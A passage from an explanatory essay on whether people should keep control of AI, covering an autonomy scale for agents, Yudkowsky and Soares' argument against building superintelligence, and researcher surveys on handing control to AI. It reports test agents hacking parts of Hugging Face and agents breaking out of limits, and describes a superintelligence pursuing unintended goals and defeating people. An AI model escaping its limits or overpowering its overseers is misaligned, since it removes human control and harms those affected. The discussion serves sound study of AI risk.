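| Tool caller | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | It looks up a date in a calendar |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to continue | It uses approved tools until it has booked a trip |
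| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | It writes its own program to get into a booking system |

Mitchell and her colleagues argue that the more control people give up to an AI agent, the greater the risks to people. An agent needs access to private data to be useful, and one early mistake can spoil every later step. People may also trust it too much because it writes fluently. The researchers found no clear benefit from full autonomy that would outweigh these harms. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers indicated a huge Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by checking other systems.

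The scale is harder to apply in 2026, when programmers routinely use AI that writes and runs new code. The paper's main concern is code that goes beyond limits people have set, so a coding agent confined to one folder may not count as fully autonomous. But an agent can break out of its limits. The Harvard Crimson reports that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and her colleagues wrote their warning.

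The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is weaker than it was in 2025, since agents now finish software projects that would take people days. Mitchell and her colleagues could reply that agents working within firm limits can provide most of this benefit. Their argument does not depend on superintelligence, so even someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away could accept the argument.

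### The case against building superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think nobody could control a superintelligence built with present methods. They argue this in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in *The Problem*, a separate introduction written with colleagues (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025). *The Problem* says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction."

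They first argue that AI will not stop at human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, took three days to go from knowing nothing about the game to far surpassing every human player. They also expect a superintelligence to pursue goals, because AI that can carry out long and difficult projects has to keep working towards an outcome.

The book next argues that those goals will probably be wrong. Developers train a modern model until it behaves well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. The book compares this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar provides energy. People then invented sweeteners with almost no energy. A superintelligence might similarly satisfy its goals in ways its developers never wanted, and if people were in the way, it would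 be capable enough to defeat them.

Critics can point out that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and that a program can play millions of games in a few days, whereas a new drug needs slow trials on real patients. Current models also mostly do what people ask, which suggests that training works better than the comparison with evolution implies. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that good behaviour from an AI too weak to take over doesn't show what a stronger one would do. Much depends on whether developers can learn from tests on weaker systems how a superintelligence would behave. If so, they might improve their methods step by step, but otherwise they could have no chance to correct them after the first serious failure.

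Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and MIRI has proposed a strict treaty to do this. But their argument is about what people can control with present methods, and it doesn't require people to stay in control forever. In 2004 Yudkowsky sketched an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He and Bentham's Bulldog could both accept handing control to AI one day, though they disagree about how close anyone is to making that safe.

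Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion about what to do now. He thinks every plan for living with superintelligence hands over control, is unstable or leads to something worse. The only alternative he knows of is not to build it.

### How common these views are

In Severin Field's survey, 35% of participants thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Few researchers seem to be as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares. Even among the 59 existential risk leaders surveyed in February 2026, at most about a quarter could have put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 above 50%. The comparison is imperfect because the leaders' estimates allowed for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence.

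There is less evidence about whether researchers think people should keep control during a transition. In Field's survey, 7% said nobody should ever build AGI, but this doesn't measure support for human control, because a researcher could oppose AGI for many reasons, or want to build it and keep it under strict control. The main surveys of AI researchers did not ask about Mitchell's proposal to rule out fully autonomous agents.

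They also did not ask whether people should keep control forever. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, with a higher share inside AI companies. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote her article, and the people she met there may not be typical of the field. Her impression is that few people welcome the replacement of humanity, but many more accept a handover. Some of those people may expect a handover without wanting one, like the employee she quoted. A useful survey would measure separately what researchers expect and what they would choose.
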